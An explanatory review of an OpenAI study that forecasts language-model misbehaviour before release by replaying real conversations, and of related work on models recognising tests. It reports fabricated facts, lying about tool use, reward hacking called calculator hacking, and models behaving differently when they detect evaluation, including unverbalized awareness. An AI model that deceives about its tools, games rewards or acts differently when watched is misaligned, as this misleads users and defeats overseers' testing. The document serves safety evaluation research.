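The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed by software. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply.

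The researchers compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The other was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

Deployment simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Challenging Prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three changes of model, the real rate of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed the test, so it predicted no change. It is fair to count these as misses, because a test that no model fails cannot give a warning. Without them, the simulation was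 right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

The logarithms of the forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs (20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases). A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, whichever model is in use. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates unchanged.

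### No better than repeating the last model's rates

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
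| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation was valuable as a warning of lies about tools, which became three times as common, but it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The forecast of 1.7 was lower than GPT-5.2's rate, which implied that the problem would shrink, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

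The researchers had registered in advance the claim that the simulation would forecast more accurately than the previous model's rates, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast is right:

NLL = −( K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ) / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies examined after release, and K is the number that the grader flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value = 0.66).

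Common misbehaviour affects this score most. The simulation underestimated fabricated facts by a factor of only 2.5, but that error worsened its score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts are nine times as common. Without fabricated facts, the simulation's average is better than the alternative's. The researchers care more about errors that change the expected frequency of a harm severalfold. By that measure, the two methods had the same typical error for GPT-5.4, a factor of about 1.5, but the largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the old rates.

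The simulation came closer to the real rate than a forecast of no change did in eight of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it had changed less. The first result is partly due to how the cases were chosen, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the rate has changed. A developer cannot pick out these cases before release, because they do not yet know which rates will change.

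OpenAI filed its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed a new set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes. One was a typing error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were.

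| Version of the forecasts | Simulation against the last model's rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, real rates unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the real rates were known | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either alternative. The p-value for the final result against Challenging Prompts is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the data after seeing the outcome. The rates they derived from Challenging Prompts were also a weak baseline. For each kind of misbehaviour, they fitted a line to three earlier models, and for non-violent crime the line gave 0.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4.

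### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the replay does not work like ChatGPT, or because people's conversations have changed since the old ones took place. The researchers separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 in two sets of conversations. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its rate of misbehaviour in conversations from GPT-5.2's period of use, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate in replayed conversations from its own period, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

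r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ]

The left side is the error of the forecast. The first factor on the right compares the same model in replayed and real conversations of the same kind, so it measures how faithful the replay is. The second compares two replays that differ only in their conversations, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. That effect includes changes in what people ask and any difference that arises because a different model wrote the earlier replies.

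Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 10 times when the model replays its own conversations and 8 times when it replays the old ones. Replaying cuts the rate to a quarter, and using the old conversations cuts it by another fifth, so the forecast is a fifth of the real rate. If the old conversations had produced 20 cases instead, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the forecast would have been half the real rate.

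For GPT-5.4, the unfaithful replay accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The replay must therefore have reduced calculator hacking to about an eighth of its real rate or less. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they say they have since corrected. This is plausible because calculator hacking is misuse of a tool, but the same replay forecast the rate of lying about tools almost exactly. The paper does not report a new ChatGPT forecast made with the corrected software.

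The old conversations probably hurt the forecasts less because they were recent. They came from December 2025 and January 2026, and the real rates came from two weeks in March. People's requests may not change much in that time, but they could change far more if a new model could do something its predecessor could not. The study does not test this possibility. Rates also drifted from week to week while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. The researchers conclude that using only the latest conversations might have given better forecasts. But OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so the drift did not come only from users.

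### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. A replay has to return a result for every call, and the files and websites may have changed since the original task. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools for GPT-5.5, the new model under test. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. The simulator could consult the record of the original task, so it could answer a repeated call exactly as the real tool had, including with a failure. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it had a database of past tool calls and their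 answers and read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was run without the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it was run with all of them.

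This shows that the simulated answers look right to one judge. The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions and that judge's against each other for eight rounds, so a different judge might find flaws that this one missed. Looking realistic to a judge is also closer to fidelity than to predictivity. The rates of misbehaviour are more relevant. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates were close to those in real use, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes them as "just about" within the margin of error.

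The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper gives those forecasts but not the rates observed once staff were using the model. Comparing the forecasts with those rates would be a harder test of the simulation, because the record of the original task helps less when the new model takes a different route. A new kind of misbehaviour is likely to involve such a route. If an agent tries to read a password file that no earlier agent touched, the record contains no response to that request, so the simulator has to invent one.

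### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has recent conversations with its own models. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, only slightly better than chance.

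Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extend the comparison to five OpenAI models and call the forecasts surprisingly accurate. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of 11. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the old one.

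For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little tool use and few longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only says hello.

Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which shows, for example, whether the model had identified a claim as false. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

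Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, a testing tool developed at Anthropic, and they ranked almost the same in both tests (Spearman correlation 0.97). Petri is designed to provoke serious failures with invented conversations, so this could mean everyday failures predict serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll point out that it could also mean Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures. They were concerned that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, and found almost the same ranking with a second judge, o3. Because o3 is also from OpenAI, this check would not reveal a preference that both judges share.

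### A simulator that the policy may recognise

Unlike a robot's policy, a language model has been trained on text about tests of language models, and it may recognise when it is being tested. This evaluation awareness can make a test misleading even if its only unrealistic feature is a sign that it is a test.

Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and m₀ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

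m = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of runs that it believes are real and 0.2% of runs that it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.38%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use is 1.91%, about five times the measured rate. The error disappears if a, the share of runs the model takes for tests, is the same in testing as in use, or if the two misbehaviour rates, m₁ and m₀, are equal. Deployment simulation aims to make a the same.

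Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each run and classified it as a test or real use. A second monitor looked for explicit statements in the reasoning that the run was a test of alignment. A third looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

| Share of runs | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Capability tests |
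|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its instructions. Traditional tests were easy to identify as tests because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations were no easier to identify as tests than real ones, as the method requires.

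The table's 26.8% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 sets of tests, which supplied more than half of the runs and had a rate of 43.7%. In eight of the other sets, the reasoning never mentioned a test. The classifier still recognised nearly every run in those eight sets as a test, so identifying a test when asked is different from mentioning it unprompted.

GPT-5.2 also had an advantage in the table's simulated conversations, because the earlier replies were its own. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations that another model began. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models can detect, more often than chance, that someone has inserted or edited the earlier replies attributed to them. A new model might therefore notice that a conversation is a replay. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring, because it used GPT-5.2's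 conversations and was still fairly accurate. It predicted that GPT-5.4's reasoning would mention an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the rate in real use was 2.2.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found patterns in the internal activity of several open models that correspond to this awareness, then strengthened or weakened them. This changed how the models responded to harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Some models may comply more readily when they recognise a test, because no real harm seems likely. Awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

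*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about such tests, describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In it, suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. This would be expected if awareness of being tested had been restraining the model. However, a feature for suspicious content may also help a model to be cautious with real fraud, so suppressing it could increase misbehaviour for that reason too. A third kind of experiment edits the model's written reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier work found that inserting or deleting thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly.

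Other results suggest a small effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference of more than one percentage point in how often they complied, depending on whether they seemed to be observed. It also cites a 2026 finding that mentioning a test in the reasoning has little effect on what the model then does. Studies that only compare runs with and without such mentions are hard to interpret, because an obviously artificial request for help with a crime may cause a model both to mention a test and to refuse, without one causing the other. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) describes the link between such mentions and refusal as a correlation that varies from prompt to prompt.

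Evidence suggests that awareness of being tested can change behaviour in some models and some tests. The effect varies too much in size and direction for testers to correct scores for it.

A model may also act on its awareness that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that anyone who monitors only a model's output would miss this. A 2026 overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos behaved as if it recognised tests, with no trace of this in its reasoning. Two of the three measures in the deployment study depend on the model's written reasoning, but the classifier does not. Its similar results of 5.38% and 5.12% are therefore the strongest evidence that the simulated conversations contain few clues.

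Models' awareness of being tested has already limited what outside reviewers can conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an independent evaluator declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but said it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

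### Missing conversations, shared graders and rare failures

The ChatGPT forecasts apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers used conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that calls the models directly, OpenAI staff, Temporary Chats (which are not kept in a user's history) and every conversation with an attached file. Misbehaviour may be more or less common in the excluded traffic. For example, people might choose a Temporary Chat for a sensitive subject, and a model summarising an attached contract can invent facts in different ways.

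Comparing the forecast with real use tests the replay but not the graders, because the same graders produce both rates. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts, it halves both the forecast and the rate measured in real use, so the forecast looks accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, but the graders often rely on the model's reasoning to detect deception. If future models reason less openly, the graders could miss more deception, which would lower both rates.

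The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same weakness. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that an audit of simulated conversations would have detected it before release. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, but this assumes the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times.

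OpenAI puts the method's limit at failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as researchers do for rare crashes in driving simulations. This would still miss failures that depend on abilities that no old conversation requires. They recommend continuing adversarial tests for these cases.

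OpenAI also did every part of the study itself, from building the models and choosing the conversations and kinds of misbehaviour to supplying the graders and measuring the real rates. The study is still more credible than a developer's usual account of its own product, because OpenAI filed its forecasts in advance and published the unfavourable results. No outside group appears to have repeated it by early October 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions no independent check. Researchers elsewhere can replay WildChat, but they cannot compare the results with OpenAI's real rates. Another company could repeat the whole procedure with its own models and users, and an outside evaluator could do so if a developer gave it access to the conversations.
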